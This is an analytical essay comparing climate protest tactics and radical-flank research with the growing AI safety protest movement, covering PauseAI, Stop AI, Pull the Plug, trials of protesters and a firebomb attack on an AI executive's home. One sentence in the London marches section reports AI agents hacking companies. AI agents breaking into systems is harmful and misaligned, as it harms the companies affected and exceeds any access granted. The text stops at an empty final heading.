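# Climate activism as a model and a warning for AI safety advocacy

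## Which climate tactics have AI safety groups taken up?

Climate activism, which presses governments and companies to cut greenhouse gas emissions, grew out of the environmental movement of the 1970s. It includes charities with professional lobbyists as well as small groups whose members glue themselves to roads. AI safety advocacy is much younger. Its campaigners want to prevent harm from advanced artificial intelligence, and many of them most fear that companies will build uncontrollable systems that could cause human extinction. Until about 2023, few of them tried to mobilise the public. Since then, several groups have begun to march, petition and occasionally break the law, often with climate campaigners as their model. The links are closest in Britain, where some of the same people and organisations now work on both causes.

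### Three climate strategies

Friends of the Earth began in the United States in 1969 and opened a British branch in 1971. Its supporters pay for staff who research policy, brief politicians and take governments to court, while local groups press their own representatives. Its best-known British climate campaign, the Big Ask, started in 2005 and asked only for a law requiring the government to cut emissions on a fixed schedule. Almost 200,000 people contacted their members of Parliament about it, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. The theory behind this work is that politicians act when they have a workable proposal and evidence that voters want it. The approach combines an inside game, which seeks change through expert advice, lobbying or jobs within companies and governments, with an outside game, which seeks it through public pressure such as protests, petitions and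 mass letters.

Extinction Rebellion gave up most insider tactics, such as lobbying. Activists from a small British network called Rising Up! launched it in 2018 as another of their campaigns, and it soon outgrew the network. That November its members blocked five bridges in London. In April 2019 they occupied Waterloo Bridge, Oxford Circus and other sites for more than a week, and police arrested over 1,000 people. The group had planned for arrests as part of its civil disobedience, which is open, nonviolent lawbreaking for a political cause, usually with arrest accepted. Roger Hallam, one of its founders, argued that decades of letters and orderly marches had failed, and that thousands of people willing to go to jail would burden the police and courts until ministers had to negotiate. He relied on the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's early finding that nonviolent campaigns succeeded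 once 3.5% of a population took part, although most of Chenoweth's cases were attempts to bring down a government or end an occupation rather than change a policy.

Extinction Rebellion made three demands of the government: tell the truth about the climate, cut net emissions to zero by 2025, and set up a citizens' assembly and follow its decisions. A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear from experts, deliberate and make recommendations. Extinction Rebellion wanted one because it thought elected politicians were too worried about the next election and too close to industry to impose the necessary burdens. House of Commons committees convened a climate assembly of 108 people in 2020, but its recommendations were not binding.

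Mass occupations require large numbers of people, so some activists turned to methods that a few dozen could carry out. Fortune (2021) described how Insulate Britain, an offshoot of Extinction Rebellion that wanted the government to insulate homes, blocked the M25 motorway around London, its members often glued to the road. Nine of them were jailed in November 2021 for defying an injunction. Just Stop Oil followed in 2022 with a similarly narrow demand, that the British government license no new oil, gas or coal projects. Its members blocked fuel terminals, climbed gantries over the M25 and, in October 2022, threw tomato soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in the National Gallery. This was disruptive protest, which deliberately interrupts ordinary activity, and it relied on news coverage for the pressure that large crowds had provided in 2019. The group accepted that many people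 would dislike it, but believed that attention would still force politicians to deal with the issue. Researchers have since tested that theory. In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced that it would end its street actions and said that its demand had become government policy. By then courts had sentenced several of its members to years in prison.

### The inside game and Hoel's proposal

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in a newsletter on AI policy, describes an AI safety movement that at first worked mostly behind the scenes. Its members took research jobs at the leading AI companies, advised governments or joined think tanks. Its results included President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which imposed some transparency on developers. Britain's AI Security Institute hired technical staff from the leading companies to test new models, and the European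 Union's AI Act of 2024 included a requirement for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. But the Trump administration rescinded the executive order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. In August 2025, industry backers launched a network of political funds with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI. Advisers who depend on a sympathetic government have little with which to counter that spending when the government changes, and they have no body of voters to call on.

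The writer Erik Hoel had proposed a different course in 2023. Hoel argued that nobody in 1970 had a complete plan to solve climate change, and that the right response was activism rather than waiting for a plan or giving up. He concluded that AI campaigners should copy whatever had worked for climate activists, which he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". His argument answers an objection that comes naturally in a technical field, that people should not raise an alarm before they know the fix. It is less helpful for choosing tactics. Friends of the Earth has lobbied for half a century, while panic and outrage sound more like Extinction Rebellion, and the two organisations disagreed about many things. Hoel also assumes that climate activism worked.

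Some AI safety advocates draw on their own experience of climate work. Felix de Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, began his career in environmental policy and told Transformer that the climate movement had taught him not to trust industry or let it "set the narrative". He cited Exxon, which lied about the effects of fossil fuels, and complained that some people in AI safety still sort AI companies into good and bad ones when all of them are in the same race. This lesson matters more than any single tactic, because the inside game depends on having friends inside those companies. Former climate activists do not all agree, however. Minh Nguyen, who switched to AI safety in 2021, opposes an alliance with the broader groups that dislike AI.

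### The AI groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. The group wants an international treaty to pause the development of the most capable general AI systems. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, the idea for this demand came from an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks. PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal. They hold small protests outside company offices and write to politicians. The British branch's *One year of PauseAI UK* records that several people who attended one of its weekend events went on to meet their members of the European Parliament, and PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* describes another way of reaching legislators. Although PauseAI holds protests, its tactics are closer to the Big Ask than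 to the occupation of Waterloo Bridge.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who came from animal welfare campaigning. Elmore has said that its protests are often tiny because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher, leads PauseAI UK and looks to the British campaign against the slave trade for encouragement. Climate activism is one of several models for these groups.

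Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 because they wanted to take illegal direct action and PauseAI's leaders refused. Stop AI seeks a permanent ban, while PauseAI seeks a halt. Its main method is civil disobedience, most visibly blocking the doors of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in San Francisco. It resembles Extinction Rebellion in its willingness to face arrest but is closer in size to Just Stop Oil. The British climate groups mostly disrupted the public to put pressure on the government, whereas Stop AI obstructs the companies directly. The activists who went on hunger strike over AI in 2025 also targeted companies. Climate hunger strikers had addressed governments, but Michael Trazzi fasted outside the London offices of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He named Gandhi as his inspiration and thought one-day protests were too easy for a company to ignore.

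ControlAI lobbies politicians and holds no demonstrations. It began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI start-up, and has persuaded members of both Houses of Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. It supports this lobbying with advertising, paid online videos and, during the government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, a blimp. Before the summit it also used a YouGov poll in which, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), 60% of the British public backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. Most of these tactics would be familiar to a Friends of the Earth lobbyist, but ControlAI lacks that group's dues-paying members and local branches. Its head, Andrea Miotti, has nonetheless written in *TIME* that the world needs a global movement against superintelligence.

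Pull the Plug borrows most directly from climate activism. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025. Its chief demand is Extinction Rebellion's third demand applied to AI. Pull the Plug's *About Us* calls on the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions, and warns that the group will otherwise convene an assembly itself. The group describes itself as nonviolent and not against AI. It is mainly concerned with present issues: jobs, surveillance, the use of artists' work without permission, and the electricity and water that data centres consume. Lurken sees no need to choose between these and the fear of extinction. So far the group has not adopted Extinction Rebellion's mass arrests, but it has caused some disruption. In September 2026 one of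 its activists halted a panel at an AI event in London, according to *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi*, a report by Turkey's state news service, Anadolu Agency.

Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), by one of its media volunteers, explicitly adapts the group's three climate demands to AI: tell the truth about the risks, act now to create strong safeguards, and decide together through bodies such as citizens' assemblies. The second demand no longer includes a target and date that anyone could check, as the climate version did with "net zero by 2025". The volunteer also applies an old argument against personal carbon footprints, that consumers cannot solve a structural problem through their purchases, to people who hope to choose an ethical chatbot.

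### The London marches

Two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind in 2023, according to Miller, who was one of them (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). A protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug led a march past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google around King's Cross. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* put it at about 300 people at its peak, and PauseAI (2026) claimed a little over 300. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the discussion assembly that followed. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote of "thousands", which the organisers' own counts rule out.

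The marchers' main demand in February was that the heads of the AI companies publicly support a pause. Many people had come for other reasons, and data centres and their water use came up often. Global Action Plan, an environmental charity coordinating protests against data centres that weekend, supported the march.

Interest grew because of news about AI itself. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that the technology could wipe out humanity in the near future. Reports of AI agents hacking companies were already circulating. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, Foot reported, and campaigners gathered at the gates of Downing Street. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles the volunteer Laiba Rehman, who had paused an astrophysics degree to campaign and helped to organise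 an emergency protest after Coxon's warning.

Few of the new supporters joined street protests. On 21 November, PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper Ciudad CCS, put the turnout at about 1,000, while Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported only hundreds. Either way, it was probably PauseAI's largest march, but it was small for London, where police arrested more people during Extinction Rebellion's April 2019 occupations than attended this march.

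Two weeks later, on 5 December, Pull the Plug led its own march over the same route, behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported hundreds of marchers and named Extinction Rebellion as joint organiser. Mills's report is a brief item on a minor news site, but Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, for an Indian outlet, also lists Extinction Rebellion among the groups that took part. Pull the Plug's form, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, invited people to join a "Climate" bloc, alongside blocs for trade unionists and students. Older charities are joining in too, and Friends of the Earth Scotland's *Stop AI Data Centres* advertised a march in Edinburgh for 14 November. February's march in London toured company offices, but both autumn marches there ended at Downing Street, so the AI groups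 have moved towards the climate movement's usual target, the government.

It is unclear whether marches can grow fast enough. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a scenario in which protests double in size every seven months until a million people fill Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations on a pause. The crowd had been doubling about every five months since February if 1,000 people came in November, or every year if 500 did. At the scenario's rate, 300 marchers would not become a million until the end of 2032, whereas Rehman thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years.

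## Does disruptive climate protest help or harm its cause?

Just Stop Oil expected people to dislike its protests but thought they would work anyway. Politicians and some prominent climate communicators called the protests counterproductive. The two sides often had different effects in mind. Blocking a road may change what people think of the protesters, how much they support other climate groups, whether they want the policy the protesters demand, and what the government does, and it can improve one of these while making another worse.

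Disruptive protest almost certainly damages the protesters' own reputation. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) reports a YouGov survey from the summer of 2023 in which only 16% of the British public viewed the group favourably. Harm to the cause is harder to establish, partly because people are poor judges of their own reactions. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of respondents said that disruptive protest reduced their support for efforts to address climate change, and 13% said it increased it. Yet in an experiment, reminding some respondents of such protests had no effect on their beliefs about climate change. Polls that ask people whether a protest reduced their support may mostly measure irritation.

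### How radicals could affect moderates

Sociologists call the groups in a movement with the more extreme tactics or demands its radical flank. Moderate groups use conventional tactics or make milder demands. In the climate movement, for example, Just Stop Oil is part of the radical flank and Friends of the Earth is a moderate group. A radical flank effect is a change in public support for the moderate groups caused by the radical flank, and it is positive if support rises and negative if it falls. Herbert Haines introduced the idea in a 1984 study of the American civil rights movement. He found that white donors gave more to moderate black organisations as more radical ones became prominent.

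One explanation is contrast, since a charity that organises petitions looks more reasonable next to people who glue themselves to roads. Another is salience, which is how prominent an issue is in the news and in people's minds, whatever their opinion of it. Moderates can use the attention that radicals attract. Radicals may also strengthen the moderates' bargaining position, because a government that refuses to meet people who block motorways may agree to meet a charity that wants much the same thing. An organiser of Singapore's 2019 climate rally described turning to radical protest for this reason, in a comment on research by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest. Singapore later set a target of net zero emissions by 2050 and raised its planned carbon tax, but many other countries tightened their targets around that time. Public surveys reveal little about this effect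 because bargaining pressure works on officials.

The main danger is that people who dislike the radicals will come to dislike everyone on the same side. This depends partly on whether they see radicals and moderates as one group or two. Opponents of a movement have reason to blur the difference, but moderates can emphasize it. *They're going too far* describes an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults in which moderate climate activists gained public support by distancing themselves from radicals.

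### The M25 study

The best evidence from a real campaign comes from Just Stop Oil's protests on the M25 motorway. From 7 to 11 November 2022, the group's members climbed gantries and stopped traffic. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance, so it could commission a YouGov survey of a nationally representative sample on 4 November. YouGov surveyed the same people again from 14 November, and 1,415 of the original 1,741 replied. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the results in *Nature Sustainability*.

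YouGov questioned the same 1,415 people twice, and the share who said they supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Two separate samples of that size could easily differ this much by chance, since the 95% margin of error for the difference would be about 3.7 points, but questioning the same people twice removes much of that noise. Average support, on a seven-point scale, rose from 4.35 to 4.41. Chance alone would produce that change about 3% of the time, but this does not show that Just Stop Oil caused the rise.

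Social Change Lab compared the change in each person's awareness of Just Stop Oil, measured on a four-point scale from "nothing at all" to "a great deal", with the change in that person's view of Friends of the Earth. Each extra step of awareness was associated with a rise of 0.14 points in how similar people felt to Friends of the Earth's activists and 0.09 points in support for the group, both on seven-point scales. Both associations are statistically significant (p = 0.004 and p = 0.007) but small. Average awareness rose by 0.21 of a step, so on these figures it accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in support.

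The *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions* also asked whether the government should stop exploring for new fossil fuels, stop granting new oil and gas licences, and pay for home insulation. Support for these policies rose from 4.28 to 4.49, but people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were no more likely to have become more supportive. If anything, they had moved slightly the other way, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). They were also no more willing to donate to Friends of the Earth, sign its petitions or go to its events. At best, the blockade earned the charity some goodwill but did not win support for the policies both groups wanted.

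COP27, the United Nations climate summit in Egypt, ran from 6 to 18 November and overlapped with the protests. Social Change Lab thinks news from the summit caused most of the rise in support for climate policy, and accepts that it may also have increased support for Friends of the Earth. But it argues that the summit cannot easily explain the link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth, because no such link appeared for climate policy. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, since somebody who followed climate news more closely that fortnight could have heard more about Just Stop Oil and warmed to a familiar charity without changing their mind about oil licences.

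Another objection concerns the awareness question. After the protests, 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, but about 60% said they had heard of a campaign group that the researchers had invented. One reader of the study suggested that it was really measuring a wish to seem well informed about the environment. The researchers agreed that 92% was too high, but replied that the survey had described both groups, so respondents would have known that Just Stop Oil used disruptive tactics. This reply does not address exaggeration. The better defence is that a person who always exaggerates would have done so in both surveys, so comparing their two answers cancels this out.

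The descriptions also invited people to contrast Friends of the Earth with Just Stop Oil. Before the questions about Friends of the Earth, they introduced it as a charity that used petitions and legal challenges, and Just Stop Oil as a group that blocked roads, with photographs of each. Social Change Lab accepts that its survey may have strengthened the effect. The policy questions came before the descriptions, which may be one reason the answers to them showed no similar benefit.

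### What the experiments found about moderate groups

Experiments avoid the problem of the summit, because researchers decide at random who reads about which protest. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports experiments in which participants read about a group that used either peaceful or radical tactics, then all read the same description of a moderate group in the same movement. In the climate experiment, with 1,656 Americans, the radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Support for the moderate group averaged 73.2 out of 100 among people who had read about radical tactics and 69.3 among those who had read about peaceful ones. In an experiment on animal rights with 1,116 people, the averages were 5.25 and 5.01 on a seven-point scale.

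The effect was small in both of these experiments, with a d of about 0.14. This measure is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which reflects how widely the answers vary, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The radicals lost much more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99. Participants who had read about radical tactics rated the moderate group as less radical and felt closer to it, while radical demands made little difference to how people saw the moderates. Simpson and colleagues point out that their method encourages participants to contrast the two groups, since they read about one after the other.

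*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies with different results. The British study, of 485 people, concerned student protests against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. Support for a peaceful group was higher when a second group harassed people and injured a security guard than when both groups were peaceful (4.12 against 3.36 out of 7, d = 0.50). In the American study, of 455 people, which concerned a campaign against fracking, the peaceful group made no statistically significant gain (d = 0.16), but the violent group had less support when the other group was peaceful than when both were violent (d = 0.54).

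The American result is less of a contradiction than it appears. Each version of the article had about 150 readers, but a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found would require about 800. The American estimate of 0.16 is very close to theirs, and the British result is the unusual one.

Small samples do not explain the main evidence on the other side. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment in which a representative sample of 8,001 French people read about actions ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The more extreme actions did not increase support for a more moderate climate group, and they made people less willing to join the movement. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) also found no benefit to moderates. Their 1,698 German participants read about a protest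 beside the transport ministry in Berlin, either in a park or blocking the street. The version they read did not affect their feelings about the school strike movement Fridays for Future or how likely they were to vote for any of the main parties. Participants already knew these groups well, and one short article may not have been enough to change their minds.

A positive effect may also be brief and depend on the audience. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 readers' comments. They compared the more moderate Fridays for Future with Last Generation, which blocked roads. For every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous month, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7% on left-leaning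 news sites and fell by 5% on right-leaning ones. The gain on the left did not last, and over longer periods support for Fridays for Future among left-leaning commenters rose more slowly when Last Generation was heavily covered. People who comment on news sites are unusually political, so the public may be less divided. Simpson and colleagues found no such difference between Republicans and Democrats.

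Disruptive protest seems more likely to have a small positive effect on moderates than a negative one, at least for a while, but the French experiment is a good reason not to count on that.

### Support for the policy

The evidence on support for policy is mixed too, but large losses are rare. In Joly and colleagues' experiment, blocking the street reduced approval of the protest from 8.0 to 5.9 on a scale of 1 to 11, while support for the protesters' demands stayed the same. The comparison is particularly clean because the cause and location did not change, but the participants were volunteers recruited online, more male and more left-leaning than the German public. Simpson and colleagues also found no loss of support for climate policy.

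Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a study in which Jarren Nylund and colleagues found that disruptive protest can help its cause. They had 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British people read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded a building and sprayed it with paint. Both samples supported the disruptive activists less. In the British sample, which answered more detailed questions, reading about the disruptive protest also increased people's concern about climate change and their intention to act on it. Whether the target was a fossil fuel company or a shopping centre made no difference. Nylund suggests that climate change is now so widely recognised that people can dislike the protesters without turning against the cause.

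The French experiment contradicts this, because extreme tactics also reduced support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. *The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, contradicts it too. In all six of its experiments, which covered several movements, extreme protests reduced support for the movement, and in five they also reduced support for its central cause. Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that harm appears mostly in laboratory studies of fictional groups, which record people's first annoyance, and less often in studies of real campaigns, where people have time to get used to the protests. The M25 study fits this explanation, but Simpson and colleagues also used fictional groups and found no such harm.

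Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a trial that compared 2,573 people who had just read a real news article about a disruptive environmental protest with 649 who had not. The researchers randomly chose 100 British articles, favouring those with more readers. Reading one made the environment more salient. This supports the activists' claim about attention, though it does not show how long the effect lasts.

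### What the British government did

Berglund and colleagues separate what happened to a protest's demand from what happened to the movement that made it. People often conflate the two when they say a protest has backfired. A government can adopt a group's policy while jailing its members, as successive British governments have roughly done.

Insulate Britain, whose members blocked the M25 in the autumn of 2021, expected to be unpopular. Berglund's *Insulate Britain* argued at the time that people were unlikely to turn against insulating homes because protesters had annoyed them, and that the publicity might push insulation up the government's agenda. The protests did get publicity, and Davis (2022) counted twice as many mentions of the word "insulation" in the British press in the months after they began. But the government did not respond, and in February 2022 the group announced that it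 had failed. That November, as The Eco Experts' *Half of Brits disagree with the protest tactics of Insulate Britain* recounts, the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, promised £6 billion to insulate homes. Russia had invaded Ukraine in the meantime and gas prices had soared, which gave ministers a strong reason to save energy regardless of the protests.

Just Stop Oil attracted a lot of attention for its size. In April 2023, newspapers wrote more about it than about Extinction Rebellion, which held a march that month at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest. But only about 14% of the articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil also mentioned oil and gas licences. The share of articles that quoted activists roughly halved between April 2022 and June 2023, which gave members fewer chances to explain themselves. When Berglund and colleagues asked 250 people what the group wanted, 83% had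 heard of it, but only 17 people could describe its demand with reasonable accuracy. Many of the others thought it wanted to end all use of oil at once, as its name suggests.

The number of articles about licences themselves did rise, from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil. Public opinion then turned against the ban on new licences that the group wanted. In May 2023 more people supported a ban than opposed it, but by July more opposed it. The Conservative government was defending new licences, and its energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". By February 2025 more people again supported a ban than opposed it.

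Berglund and colleagues attribute the temporary shift to the government's arguments, especially those about dependence on Russian energy, rather than to the protests. They note that the change came mainly from Conservative voters and that few people knew what Just Stop Oil was demanding. The second point is less persuasive, because voters could be put off a policy that ministers kept associating with the group without knowing what the group demanded. This looks like guilt by association, directed at a political party instead of a moderate group. It also shows that drawing attention to an issue is risky, because opponents can use that attention too.

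Labour won the 2024 election and has kept to its policy of granting no new oil and gas licences, so Just Stop Oil got what it had asked for. It is much less clear that the group caused this. In 2021, before Just Stop Oil existed, the International Energy Agency published a path to net zero that needed no new oil and gas fields. Berglund and colleagues think it is impossible to know whether the parties would have taken different positions without the protests, and conclude that the group was neither effective nor counterproductive on this question. They do credit it with making politicians take a public stand.

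The legal response is easier to trace to the protests. The Conservative government introduced a bill to restrict demonstrations in March 2021, after Extinction Rebellion's occupations but before Insulate Britain's blockades. That November, while Insulate Britain was in the news, ministers added new offences to the bill, including "locking on", or attaching oneself to people, objects or buildings to cause serious disruption. The House of Lords rejected these additions, and the bill passed without them in 2022. It put the offence of public nuisance into statute, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Ministers brought the rejected offences back during Just Stop Oil's campaign, and they became law in the Public Order Act 2023.

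In July 2024 a judge jailed five people, including Roger Hallam, for that offence because they had planned the M25 protests that Social Change Lab had studied. They received four to five years each. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal shortened the sentences, reducing Hallam's to four years.

In the 2023 survey by Berglund and colleagues, only 29% of respondents thought prison was right for nonviolent but disruptive protest such as blocking a road, while 39% favoured a minor punishment or none. But when YouGov asked in 2024 about the sentences given to Just Stop Oil members, a majority approved. The group's unpopularity made harsh treatment easier to defend, and the new offences also apply to every other protest movement.

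## Would a radical wing help or harm AI safety?

AI safety already has a very small radical flank. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of them. OpenAI called the police. According to *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (San Francisco District Attorney's Office, 2026), officers told the protesters they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so the police gave them citations and cut the chain.

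One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* described her as the first member of the group to stand trial in the city, and said she was willing to go to jail if that spread the group's warnings. In June 2026 a jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The court sentenced her to 14 days in jail, and Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, expected her to serve seven. By comparison, the planners of Just Stop Oil's M25 protests originally received four to five years. That August, Kaufmyn spoke from jail to Democracy Now!, whose *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* introduced her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI development.

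The hunger strikes of 2025 did not obstruct anyone. Transformer reported that a handful of activists in Britain, India and the San Francisco Bay Area took part. Guido Reichstadter, Stop AI's co-founder, fasted outside Anthropic's headquarters, and Michael Trazzi spent a week outside Google DeepMind. Neither company paused its work. A company can probably ignore a hunger striker more easily than an elected government can, because it does not answer to voters.

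People now stage disruptive protests over AI for reasons other than fear of extinction. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that students occupied the company's Washington lobbying office for two hours on 10 August 2026, and that police arrested 13 of them. The students' complaints included job losses, water use and the political influence of technology companies. AI safety groups may therefore acquire a radical flank that they did not choose and whose aims they only partly share.

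### Threats and violence

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside because of an alleged threat from a man who had belonged to Stop AI. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* described a police scanner recording in which someone alleged that he might have bought weapons. Stop AI identified the man as Sam Kirchner, its other co-founder. It said that Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money, and that his remarks about nonviolence had made that member fear for the safety of AI company employees. The group had expelled him and alerted the police and the companies, but said it knew of no specific threat. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that callers had told police of a threat to "murder people". The claims against Kirchner remain allegations, and Goldman wrote that he was still missing in April 2026.

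On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, and later struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to kill the people inside. Officers allegedly found him with kerosene and a document calling for AI executives to be killed. He faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm. In state court, he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026). His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had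 ruled on the charges by July, when a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

Moreno-Gama had some contact with both protest groups. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) confirms that he joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI says he had no role in the organisation and never attended its events. Stop AI says he asked on its online forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was firmly told yes, and stopped posting.

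Both groups condemned the attack. So did the Future of Life Institute, whose president called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" (*FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home*, 2026). *You can't trust violence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds the practical objections that terrorism would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. It would also encourage them to treat AI as a security matter, which would make international cooperation harder. That last problem is especially serious for PauseAI, because a pause by treaty requires rival governments to cooperate.

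### The case for a radical wing

Supporters of civil disobedience argue that companies can ignore petitions and open letters without consequence, and that the profits from AI give them a strong reason to. Roger Hallam had reached a similar conclusion about governments and climate change. One precedent in the technology industry is the climate walkout that Amazon employees planned for September 2019. The day before it took place, the company promised to reach net zero by 2040. However, protesters who sit outside OpenAI's offices don't have the leverage those employees had, because OpenAI doesn't depend on their work.

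Radicals might also help moderates indirectly. After the attack on Altman's home, Doug McAdam, a Stanford University sociologist who studies social movements, told Duffy in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that radical outbursts had made moderates more credible in the past. He also said that the AI movement was gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people criticised its fringe. McAdam was judging from history and had no measurements of opinion about AI.

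Charlie Harrison, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as charlieh943, makes the related claim that Extinction Rebellion's radical demand for net zero by 2025 helped bring the more moderate target of 2050 into the mainstream. He offers no evidence for this, and the timeline casts doubt on it. British ministers asked their official climate advisers about a net zero target in October 2018, the month before Extinction Rebellion blocked bridges in London. The advisers recommended 2050 in May 2019, and Parliament adopted it in June. Extinction Rebellion's occupations in April 2019 may have made the target easier to pass, but the process that led to it had already begun.

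Even if Harrison is right, AI safety may not need lawbreakers to get this benefit. PauseAI obeys the law, but its demand for a worldwide halt is radical enough to make a rule that companies must publish their safety tests look modest. Simpson and colleagues found that radical demands did little for a moderate group's popularity, but did not test whether such demands made milder policies look more reasonable. By August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was urging OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development, citing recent incidents and the danger of misuse. The behaviour of AI systems may therefore have done more than protest to make the idea of a pause respectable.

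### Guilt by association

Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public sees them as clearly distinct. He thinks the public is very unlikely to make that distinction in AI safety. Few people outside expert circles know its arguments or organisations, so a protest may be the first thing they hear about the field. It also has political opponents who would happily blame the whole field for the actions of a few, and shared funders make that easier. Leicht recalls the damage AI safety suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and donor convicted of fraud in 2023. He advises funders and policy organisations to keep well away from attempts to build a popular movement.

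The reaction to the April attack partly supports him. Some commentators online called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both protest groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction could radicalise anxious young people even if nobody called for violence. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible". The funding link is also real, since the Future of Life Institute, which itself lobbies governments, is PauseAI's largest single funder.

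On the other hand, Jason Wolfe, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers", although he took a kinder view of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full. The attack also did not stop PauseAI from growing. Tens of thousands of people signed up to its British campaign five months later, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Guilt by association may still have hurt the movement among officials and donors, where the damage would be harder to see.

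Another objection is that AI activists are copying Extinction Rebellion too early. Climate protesters can appeal to a scientific consensus that took decades to form. Without one, a blockade over human extinction may look like a caricature of doomsaying. Defenders of protest reply that experts already agree enough to justify action. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined leading scientists in signing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, 86% of AI researchers consider the problem of controlling AI real and important. But researchers who agree on that can still disagree about how likely extinction is or how soon it could come. The objection is therefore stronger against activists who present extinction as a near certainty than against those who say the risk is too high to accept.

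### Rebels and change agents

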